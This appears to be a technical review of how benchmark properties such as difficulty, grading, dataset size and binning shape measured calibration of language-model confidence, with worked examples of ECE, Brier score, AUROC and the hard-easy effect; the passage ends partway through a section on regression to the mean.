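# How dataset properties affect the calibration of language-model confidence on factuality benchmarks

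## Confidence, correctness and the measures of calibration

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number from 0 to 1, meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecast. If it puts the chance of rain at 70% on a number of days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Calibration matters for language models because they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Calibrated confidence would let a user or another program decide which answers to accept and which to check.

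Factuality benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or writing tasks with some way of checking whether the model got the facts right. A model's measured calibration depends a good deal on which benchmark is used. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer questions and state the probability that each answer was right. With the same model and way of asking, the calibration error (0 is perfect) was 0.02 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 0.20 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 0.35 on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. Newer models show the pattern too. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared several methods of estimating confidence on models that reason at length before they answer. Nearly all the methods were badly calibrated on the medical questions of MedMCQA and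 better calibrated on two broader tests, MMLU-Pro and BBH.

Such differences are possible because calibration is a property of a set of answers, not a single answer. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a single prediction with confidence 0.7 is off by 0.3 if it is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Confidence of 70% can match accuracy only over many predictions. A calibration result therefore applies to a particular combination of a model, a method of estimating confidence and a set of questions.

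### One question from prompt to score

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "In a Shakespeare play, Launcelot Gobbo is whose servant?" as an illustration. The experimenter puts the question into a prompt, often with an instruction to answer briefly. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. How it picks depends on a setting called temperature. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most probable token. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "Shylock" on one run, "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" on another and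 "Jessica", who is Shylock's daughter, on a third.

Suppose the model answers "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" and some method gives this answer a confidence of 0.7. A grader, which may be a simple rule or another language model, compares it with the reference answer, "Shylock", which the benchmark lists as correct. A rule that requires identical strings marks the answer wrong, while a grader that compares meanings marks it right. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the grader because exact matching rejects many good answers when a benchmark lists only one wording.

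The grade is converted to an outcome of 1 or 0, and measures of calibration use only the confidence and this outcome. For this answer, with a confidence of 0.7, the squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the outcome is 1 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is 0. The second error is more than five times as large, although the answer's wording and confidence are the same.

### Four ways to estimate confidence

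Token-probability methods compute confidence from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For an answer *y* of *L* tokens to a prompt *x*, the probability of the whole answer is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, found that this simple product is hard to beat when answers are short. It penalises length, however. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of two tokens gets 0.81 and an answer of seven tokens gets 0.48. The usual remedy is to take the *L*-th root of the product, which gives 0.9 in both cases. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, read this step, called length normalisation,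 as an assertion that uncertainty does not depend on length on average. They consider that roughly true of some tasks and false of others. On TriviaQA, for instance, where reference answers are short, a long answer may well be a more doubtful one.

A further assumption is that the answer has one natural wording. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" as two wordings of the same answer. The model divides its probability between them, so each gets a low probability even when the answer itself is not in doubt. Training also affects calibration. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied base models, which are trained only to predict text. When they tested versions trained further on human feedback, the token probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but setting the temperature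 to 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests.

Consistency methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how far they agree in meaning. In the simplest version, the confidence is the share of samples that mean the same as the answer in question:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{|C|}{M},$$

where *M* is the number of samples and *C* is the semantic class of the answer, the group of samples that say the same thing in whatever words. If seven of ten samples name Shylock, the confidence is 0.7. To form the classes, Kuhn and colleagues use a smaller model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and they put two answers in the same class if each follows from the other in the context of the question. They labelled 300 samples by hand to check this procedure and found it right in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and in 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given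 passages.

The best-known consistency method is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over the classes:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x).$$

Here P(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of the sampled answers in class *c*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also gives a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each class instead, for models that do not expose their token probabilities.

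Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one class with probability 0.9, so the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score, which should be higher for answers more likely to be wrong. It is not a probability, and with ten samples it can range from 0 to about 2.3.

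Agreement among a model's sampled answers is a good sign of correctness only if all correct answers to the question mean the same thing and the model's mistakes vary between samples. Farquhar and colleagues aim their method at confabulations, which they define as errors that change with the random seed. They say that it does not help when the model has learned a misconception from its training data, because the model then gives the same wrong answer every time. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that when a question has several correct answers, the samples may disagree even though all of them are correct.

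Grouping answers into classes also takes some judgement. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure put these answers in different classes, making the model seem uncertain when it hardly was.

Verbalised confidence is the number a model writes when asked how confident it is. In the basic prompt of Tian and colleagues, the model gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct in one reply. In other versions, it gives up to four guesses with a probability for each, or gives the probability in a second reply. In another, it chooses from a list of phrases such as "almost certain", which the experimenters convert to numbers. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it is the natural choice for commercial systems. It did well in their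 tests. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.14 when confidence was measured by agreement among ten samples.

The method assumes that stated confidence falls as the risk of error rises, but the evidence for this is poor. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stated values mostly lie between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. On long scientific questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy for models trained to follow instructions, and a slight improvement for reasoning models.

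According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), current models still routinely state 90–100% confidence and are right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while the confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied somewhat more. If a model's stated confidence hardly varies, its calibration on a benchmark depends mostly on its accuracy there.

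*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Two of the models gave better probabilities than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Self-evaluation shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. In the prompt of Kadavath and colleagues, the question and the proposed answer come first, and then the words "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". The confidence, which they write P(True), is the probability that the model gives to option (A):

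$$P(\text{True}) = P(\text{“(A)”} \mid \text{question},\ \text{proposed answer}).$$

The assumption is that a model can recognise a correct answer even when it cannot reliably produce one. Kadavath and colleagues expected models to find it harder to judge their own samples than answers written by people, because a model's samples may lie close to the boundary between what it considers valid and invalid. Without graded examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 0.5 for typical samples and was poorly calibrated. Adding them mainly improved calibration, and did less to help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its samples before asking about one of them also helped, at least on short-answer tasks.

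Model size seems to matter too. Kadavath and colleagues had good results with a 52-billion-parameter model. Vashurin and colleagues tried the method on base models with 7 and 12 billion parameters and found it no better than random in most cases. They suspect this was because the models were too small.

### The main benchmarks

Five short-answer benchmarks recur in the experiments on calibration. TriviaQA has about 95,000 question–answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, and most studies use a sample of them. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google; Farquhar and colleagues use its open version, NQ-Open, whose questions make sense without a source text. PopQA consists of questions built by template from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It also records how often people visit the Wikipedia page of each question's subject, so researchers can separate well-known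 subjects from obscure ones. SimpleQA contains some 4,000 short questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. OpenAI chose these questions in part because its models got them wrong. AmbigQA takes questions from Natural Questions and lists the possible readings of each one, with an answer to each reading.

Two more benchmarks test long factual text. FActScore splits model-written biographies of named people into claims (single checkable statements) and looks for support for each claim in Wikipedia. LongFact contains prompts for long answers on topics from many fields, and these answers are usually graded by checking each claim with a web search. In both cases, each claim needs its own confidence and grade, since a biography with thirty claims is rarely all true or all false.

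### Four measures and one example

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Six have confidence 0.9, and five of those are correct. The other four have confidence 0.6, and one is correct.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.60. The difference, 0.18, is the model's overconfidence; a negative difference would be underconfidence.

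Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where *n* is the number of answers and *B<sub>m</sub>* is the *m*-th bin. In the example this is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.18. It equals the overconfidence because both bins err in the same direction. If one bin were overconfident and the other underconfident, the two errors would partly cancel in the overconfidence but not in the ECE. Inside a single bin they can cancel even in the ECE, and a mix of two kinds of question can look well calibrated for that reason when neither kind is.

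The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Pavlovic works through nine predictions in five bins of equal width and gets an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.18, or 0.24 if the confidence of 0.70, which falls exactly on a border, goes into the upper bin. The effect shrinks with more data, but papers also use different kinds of bins. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, while Pavlovic's formula uses bins of equal width. Since binning varies, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between ECEs from different papers means little.

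The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *z<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

The five correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the incorrect one 0.81. At 0.6, the correct answer contributes 0.16 and the three incorrect ones 0.36 each. The sum is 2.10, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten answers, is 0.21. Of this, 0.05 comes from miscalibration and is the weighted average of the two squared gaps. The remaining 0.16 would persist even if each group's confidence matched its accuracy exactly, because correct and incorrect answers within a group have the same confidence. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration, but that test is too strict, because a score of 0 requires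 full confidence in every correct answer and none in any incorrect one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks at their order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

$$AUROC = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{incorrect}}).$$

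AUROC takes its name from an equivalent definition. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) defines it as the area under the curve that plots the share of correct answers above a confidence threshold against the share of incorrect answers above it, as the threshold moves along the confidence scale. In the example, six correct and four incorrect answers form 24 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, the same confidence in 8 and the lower confidence in one. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (15 + 4) / 24 = 0.79, compared with 0.5 for chance.

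The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, asks how much the quality of the answers improves when one drops the least certain ones. Plot the mean quality of the remaining answers against the share dropped and take the area under that curve. Then compare it with the area for dropping answers at random and the area for an ideal order that drops the worst answers first:

$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{\text{unc}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}{AUC_{\text{ideal}} - AUC_{\text{random}}}.$$

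PRR is 0 for random rejection and 1 for ideal rejection. In the example, dropping the four answers with confidence 0.6 raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.83. Dropping four answers in the ideal order would have raised it to 1, so this is 58% of the possible gain. The proportion happens to be the same here at every other cut-off, so the PRR is 0.58. Vashurin and colleagues prefer PRR to AUROC for text whose quality comes in degrees, such as a summary or a translation, because AUROC needs a threshold above which a text counts as correct. They consider the thresholds set in earlier work rather arbitrary.

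### Calibration and discrimination

ECE measures calibration. AUROC and PRR measure discrimination, which is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of its absolute values. Scores can have perfect calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. In the table, the ten answers and their grades stay the same, and only the confidences of the two groups change.

| Confidence of the six / of the four | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
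|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.83 / 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The ranking of the answers is the same in the first three rows, so AUROC stays at 0.79 while ECE ranges from 0 to 0.39. In the last row, every answer gets the model's overall accuracy as its confidence, which makes calibration perfect but the confidence useless for identifying errors. Tian and colleagues make the same point about a system that guesses at random between two options and always states 50% confidence.

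Researchers use this fact to correct confidence scores after the model has produced them. In temperature scaling, they fit one number on a set of questions with known answers and use it to sharpen or flatten all the probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions turned into multiple choice, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE, and states that this cannot change AUROC. That is exactly true if the temperature acts on one confidence per answer, but only roughly true if it acts on the probabilities of more than two options. For example, a question with option probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 keeps a top value of 0.5 at any temperature, while one with 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 goes from 0.4 to 0.57 when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, which reverses their ranking. If the temperature acts on the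 tokens before the model samples its answers, the answers themselves change. Lamb and colleagues tuned the temperature in this way for consistency methods, and both calibration and discrimination improved.

Much of the literature reports discrimination but not calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidences are often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values, though either signal may still rank answers well. Semantic entropy is not on a probability scale, so its ECE is undefined until it is converted to one. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes AUROC as a common measure for uncertainty scores, which are meant to support decisions such as when to withhold an answer. But Lamb and colleagues object that work on semantic entropy and related measures had largely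 left calibration unexamined, and they found that the standard settings were poorly calibrated.

Many papers use the word "calibration" when they report only AUROC or another measure of ranking. Tian and colleagues also report ECE, but they say that they assess calibration with the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. That area depends on the order of the confidences and on overall accuracy, but not on whether answers given with 0.8 confidence are correct 80% of the time. The meaning of a claim that some type of question harms calibration therefore depends on the measure used.

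Even a well-calibrated model needs good discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones by confidence, to withhold errors without also withholding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROC values, which measure discrimination, cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, a model with a 25% error rate had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5%.

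### Where a property of the dataset can act

Launcelot Gobbo leaves Shylock to serve Bassanio during *The Merchant of Venice*. A question asking whom he serves therefore has two defensible answers, and a benchmark that lists only "Shylock" has a small flaw. A dataset property of this kind can affect a calibration result through the model's confidence, its accuracy or the grading.

A dataset property can affect confidence, accuracy or grading. Confidence is affected when a question has two correct answers, such as Shylock and Bassanio, and the model's samples divide evenly between them. A consistency method then reports 0.5, as it would for a model guessing between a right and a wrong name. Accuracy is affected when questions are hard. A benchmark full of minor characters will draw more wrong answers than one about Hamlet, and unless confidence falls by as much, the gap between confidence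 and accuracy grows. Grading is affected when the model answers "Bassanio" and the grader marks it wrong, in which case the calibration error comes from the measurement alone.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show which of the two has changed. Mean confidence and accuracy, reported separately for each type of question, show this. To test whether grading is responsible for the gap, researchers can keep the same answers and confidences, regrade the answers with corrected reference answers or a better grader, and measure how much of the gap remains.

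## Accuracy and difficulty

Measured calibration tends to get worse as benchmark questions get harder. This is partly because the usual measures of calibration depend on accuracy, so they change with it even if the model's confidence stays the same. Models also lower their confidence on harder questions, but by less than their accuracy falls.

### How accuracy alone changes the scores

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence *q*, and a share *a* of its answers is correct. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is simply the distance between the two numbers:

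$$ECE = |a - q|.$$

The squared error is (1 − *q*)² for each correct answer and *q*² for each incorrect one, which gives a Brier score of

$$BS = a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = q^2 + a(1-2q).$$

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that neither the ECE nor the Brier score measures confidence alone. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% raises its ECE from 0.10 to 0.50 and its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.49.

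A harder dataset can improve the ECE while making the Brier score worse. If the model is underconfident, lower accuracy brings it closer to its stated confidence. With *q* = 0.8, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% lowers the ECE from 0.15 to 0 but raises the Brier score from 0.07 to 0.16. The Brier score gets worse as accuracy falls whenever *q* is above 0.5.

Real confidences vary from answer to answer, but the effect remains. Yang and colleagues keep the distribution of confidence fixed among correct answers, with mean *μ*<sub>1</sub>, and among incorrect answers, with mean *μ*<sub>0</sub>, and change only the share of each. The Brier score is then still a straight line in *a*. So is the ECE, provided that the model is overconfident in every bin, because the ECE then equals mean confidence, which is *μ*<sub>0</sub> + *a*(*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>), minus accuracy:

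$$ECE = \mu_0 - \bigl[1 - (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\bigr]\,a.$$

Each ten-point drop in accuracy adds 0.09 to the ECE if correct answers have a mean confidence of 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.8, but only 0.05 if incorrect ones have a mean of 0.4. The ECE therefore rises less on a hard dataset when a model is much less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, but the effect would disappear only if confidence were 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one.

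### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues mainly compare models. They tested eight pairs of open-weight models on five datasets, pairing either a large model with a small one or a long-reasoning setting with a short one. Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE correlated at −0.670 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the better its calibration tended to look relative to the other model in the pair.

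Their remedy, accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), compares two models in three ways. The instance-aligned view keeps only the questions that both models answer correctly or both answer incorrectly, so their accuracy is identical. This retained a median of 78% of the questions. The distribution-aligned view keeps all the questions and gives the more accurate model's errors extra weight until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. In the candidate-aligned view, both models judge the same pool of answers, containing one from each model, which also shows whether a model favours its own answers.

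On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B was right 71.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.21. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 41.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.33. When Yang and colleagues reweighted the larger model's answers to an accuracy of 41.4%, its ECE rose to 0.40, higher than the smaller model's.

Such reversals were common, with the better-calibrated model changing in 265 of 720 comparisons across three ways of estimating confidence, both scores and all three views. Some reversals were fragile. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions, only 122 of the 265 persisted in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within ten points of each other. Above ten points, they did not become steadily more frequent as the gap grew.

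### What reweighting assumes

A reversal does not prove that the original ranking was wrong. To see why, take a bin of *n* answers, a share *p* of them correct, and give each correct answer the weight *k*<sub>1</sub> and each incorrect one the weight *k*<sub>0</sub>. The correct answers now have a total weight of *npk*<sub>1</sub> and the incorrect ones *n*(1 − *p*)*k*<sub>0</sub>, so the weighted accuracy in the bin is

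$$p' = \frac{p\,k_1}{p\,k_1 + (1-p)\,k_0}.$$

To move overall accuracy from *a* to *a′*, Yang and colleagues weight correct answers by *k*<sub>1</sub> = *a′*/*a* and incorrect answers by *k*<sub>0</sub> = (1 − *a′*)/(1 − *a*). Going from 80% to 40% takes weights of 0.5 and 3. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of its answers with 0.8 confidence are correct. After reweighting, accuracy in that bin is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3) = 0.40, so the weights alone make the model look overconfident by 40 points in that bin.

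A model can still be perfectly calibrated on a harder dataset if its confidence falls with its accuracy. For example, suppose a model answers easy questions with 0.95 confidence and hard ones with 0.35, and is right 95% and 35% of the time, respectively. Its accuracy is 80% on a dataset with three easy questions for every hard one, and 40% on a dataset with one easy question for every eleven hard ones. Its ECE is 0 on both. But reweighting the correct and incorrect answers from the first dataset to give 40% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.23. A less accurate model with an ECE of 0.15 would then appear better calibrated, even though the first model is perfectly calibrated on both datasets.

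A harder dataset has more hard questions, while reweighting increases the share of wrong answers without changing the questions. Yang and colleagues state that their weights assume the confidence of correct answers, and that of incorrect ones, has a similar distribution before and after the change in accuracy. A model that recognises hard questions violates this assumption. The instance-aligned view has a similar problem because it also selects answers by whether they are correct. ACE is therefore good evidence that raw comparisons are unreliable when accuracies differ a lot, but weaker evidence about which model's confidence is better.

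### One model on two datasets

ACE compares different models on one dataset. Only its reweighting can be used to compare one model across two datasets, because the datasets have no shared questions to align or shared answers to judge. The reweighting's assumption is also more doubtful here, since the datasets may differ in subject, wording and grading as well as difficulty. Reweighting still gives a useful baseline, which is the ECE the model would have on the second dataset if its right and wrong answers had the same confidences as on the first.

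Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation of this kind for TriviaQA and FreshQA, a harder set of factual questions that its makers keep up to date. The table extrapolates linearly from the raw and reweighted TriviaQA scores for stated confidence to the accuracy on FreshQA. This assumes the models are overconfident at every level of confidence.

| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy / ECE | FreshQA: accuracy / ECE | FreshQA ECE expected from accuracy |
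|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72% / 0.21 | 39% / 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% / 0.19 | 49% / 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 65% / 0.29 | 42% / 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 60% / 0.34 | 36% / 0.46 | 0.56 |

For the first two models, the fall in accuracy is enough to account for the worse calibration on FreshQA. Qwen3-8B did better than the baseline, so it must have been less confident on FreshQA in a way that its mix of right and wrong answers does not explain. Qwen3-32B did somewhat worse than the baseline. Yang and colleagues also graded the datasets differently, using string matching for TriviaQA and a language model for FreshQA. Most of the calibration gap between the datasets seems to follow arithmetically from the fall in accuracy here, but four models are too few to settle how much of it does in general.

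### The number of questions and bins

ECE also has a measurement error that depends on dataset size. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers in a bin, all with confidence 0.5, the number correct will often be 8 or 13 instead of 10 by chance, and the difference is included in ECE as miscalibration. The expected absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.09 with 20 answers in the bin and about 0.03 with 200.

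Difficulty matters here as well. For 20 answers with confidence 0.95, the expected gap is only about 0.04, because outcomes vary less when nearly all of them are correct. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the general result for the squared gap in a bin of *n* answers. Chance inflates it by

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[z] + \mathrm{Var}[c] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[c,z]\bigr),$$

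where *z* is the outcome and *c* the confidence. The inflation is largest when accuracy is near 50%, and smaller when confidence goes up and down with correctness. A benchmark on which a model is right half the time will therefore tend to show a higher ECE than an easy one of the same size, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on both.

Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, so chance inflates the measured calibration error more. Using fewer bins understates it, because more of the miscalibration cancels out within each bin. In one family of image classifiers studied by Minderer and colleagues, the choice of bins determined whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias from chance becomes negligible in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of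 questions.

Stated confidence adds another difficulty because models use so few different numbers that a small shift in a bin's border can move many answers into another bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and that going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

Benchmarks vary widely in size. Yang and colleagues used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, and 2,841 from MMLU-Pro. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly draws samples of 50 to 500 items from a set of 771 and finds that the ECE varies far more between the small samples than between the large ones. To compare two datasets fairly, researchers can cut the larger one to the size of the smaller and use the same bins for both.

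### The hard-easy effect

A model could stay calibrated on a hard dataset by lowering its confidence as much as its accuracy falls. People do not lower theirs enough. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the "hard-easy effect".

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They used six question sets and asked the models to state their confidence as a number. They preregistered the study, fixing their main analyses in advance, but made the comparison between hard and easy sets afterwards. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

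That average combines large differences in both directions. The table gives the results of two OpenAI models on four of the sets: logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT-AR), true-or-false questions (BoolQ), reading comprehension (SAT-EN) and science questions (SciQ).

| Question set | GPT-4o: accuracy / confidence | o3: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 36% / 86% | 97% / 82% |
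| BoolQ | 85% / 93% | 86% / 83% |
| SAT-EN | 93% / 79% | 98% / 76% |
| SciQ | 97% / 92% | 98% / 83% |

GPT-4o's accuracy varies by 61 points across the datasets, but its confidence varies by only 14. It is overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on reading comprehension. The logic puzzles are easy for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and it is underconfident on them. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset, and the same benchmark can make one model look overconfident and another underconfident. The average overconfidence of nine points also depends on the choice of datasets, and would have been smaller with more reading comprehension and fewer logic puzzles.

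On SciQ, o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.15 against 0.05. Higher accuracy usually goes with better calibration. The same arithmetic explains the reversal here, because when a model is underconfident, more correct answers widen the gap between its accuracy and its confidence.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 on high-school, college and expert questions in each of physics, chemistry and biology. In physics, GPT-4o's accuracy was 72%, 67% and 43% at the three levels, with ECEs of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.43. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 93%, 92% and 87%. On that assumption, its confidence fell by about 6 points while its accuracy fell by 29. The results for the other two models were similar, and all three models'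 confidence changed less with difficulty than that of the people in an earlier psychological study.

Xu and colleagues found that asking for confidence first helped. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer, then answers them in a separate prompt. For GPT-4o on expert physics, this cut the ECE from 0.43 to 0.21, and the model's confidence also followed difficulty more closely. For Llama 3 70B on college biology, where accuracy was 90%, the ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17. Much of the benefit on hard questions may therefore come from lower confidence on all questions, which by the formula |*a* − *q*| helps on hard sets and hurts on easy ones.

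### LifeEval

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone, using questions that all have the same form. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who is already 80, while guessing within one year is hard at any age.

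The true chance of success comes from American life tables. If *S<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the person survives to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* the probability that someone of that age and sex dies at that age, a guess of *k* with a margin of *r* years succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i.$$

Each guess gets an exact probability of being correct instead of a single right or wrong outcome, which removes most of the chance error in ordinary benchmarks. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as one minus the success probability of the best possible guess, so difficulty does not depend on any model's performance.

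With the one-year margin, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence reflected the difference in difficulty, but it rose by only 46 points, while the true probability rose by 82 points.

Models that reason before answering did much better than ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
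|---|---|---|
| Mean true probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The value in the last row would be 0 if confidence followed difficulty exactly and 1 if it did not vary with difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, with a mean confidence of 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. Both groups guessed about equally well, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in their ECE. This makes LifeEval a cleaner comparison than most in ACE, where one model is often far more accurate than the other.

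Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this, and found strong evidence in more than 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence in only one response, so its results are more informative. Its score on the last row was 0.18, compared with 0.177 on the 692 questions with no sign of memorised tables. Memorisation therefore does not fully explain the advantage.

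The advantage also did not hold on HaluEval, where models judge prepared answers, about half of which are false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average there and had the highest ECE of all 11 models. Difficulty is unusually easy to see in LifeEval because the margin is written in the question, whereas a question about an obscure person may look no harder than one about a famous person.

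### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues explain the hard-easy effect as regression to the mean, which can occur without any motive to appear confident. A model's estimates of question difficulty are noisy, so they vary less with the true difficulty than they should.

The explanation can be made exact. Let *t* be the true chance of success on a question, *m* its average over all questions, and *t* + *e* the model's impression, with random error *e*. With normally distributed quantities, the best estimate from this impression is

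$$c = m + s\,(t + e - m), \qquad s = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

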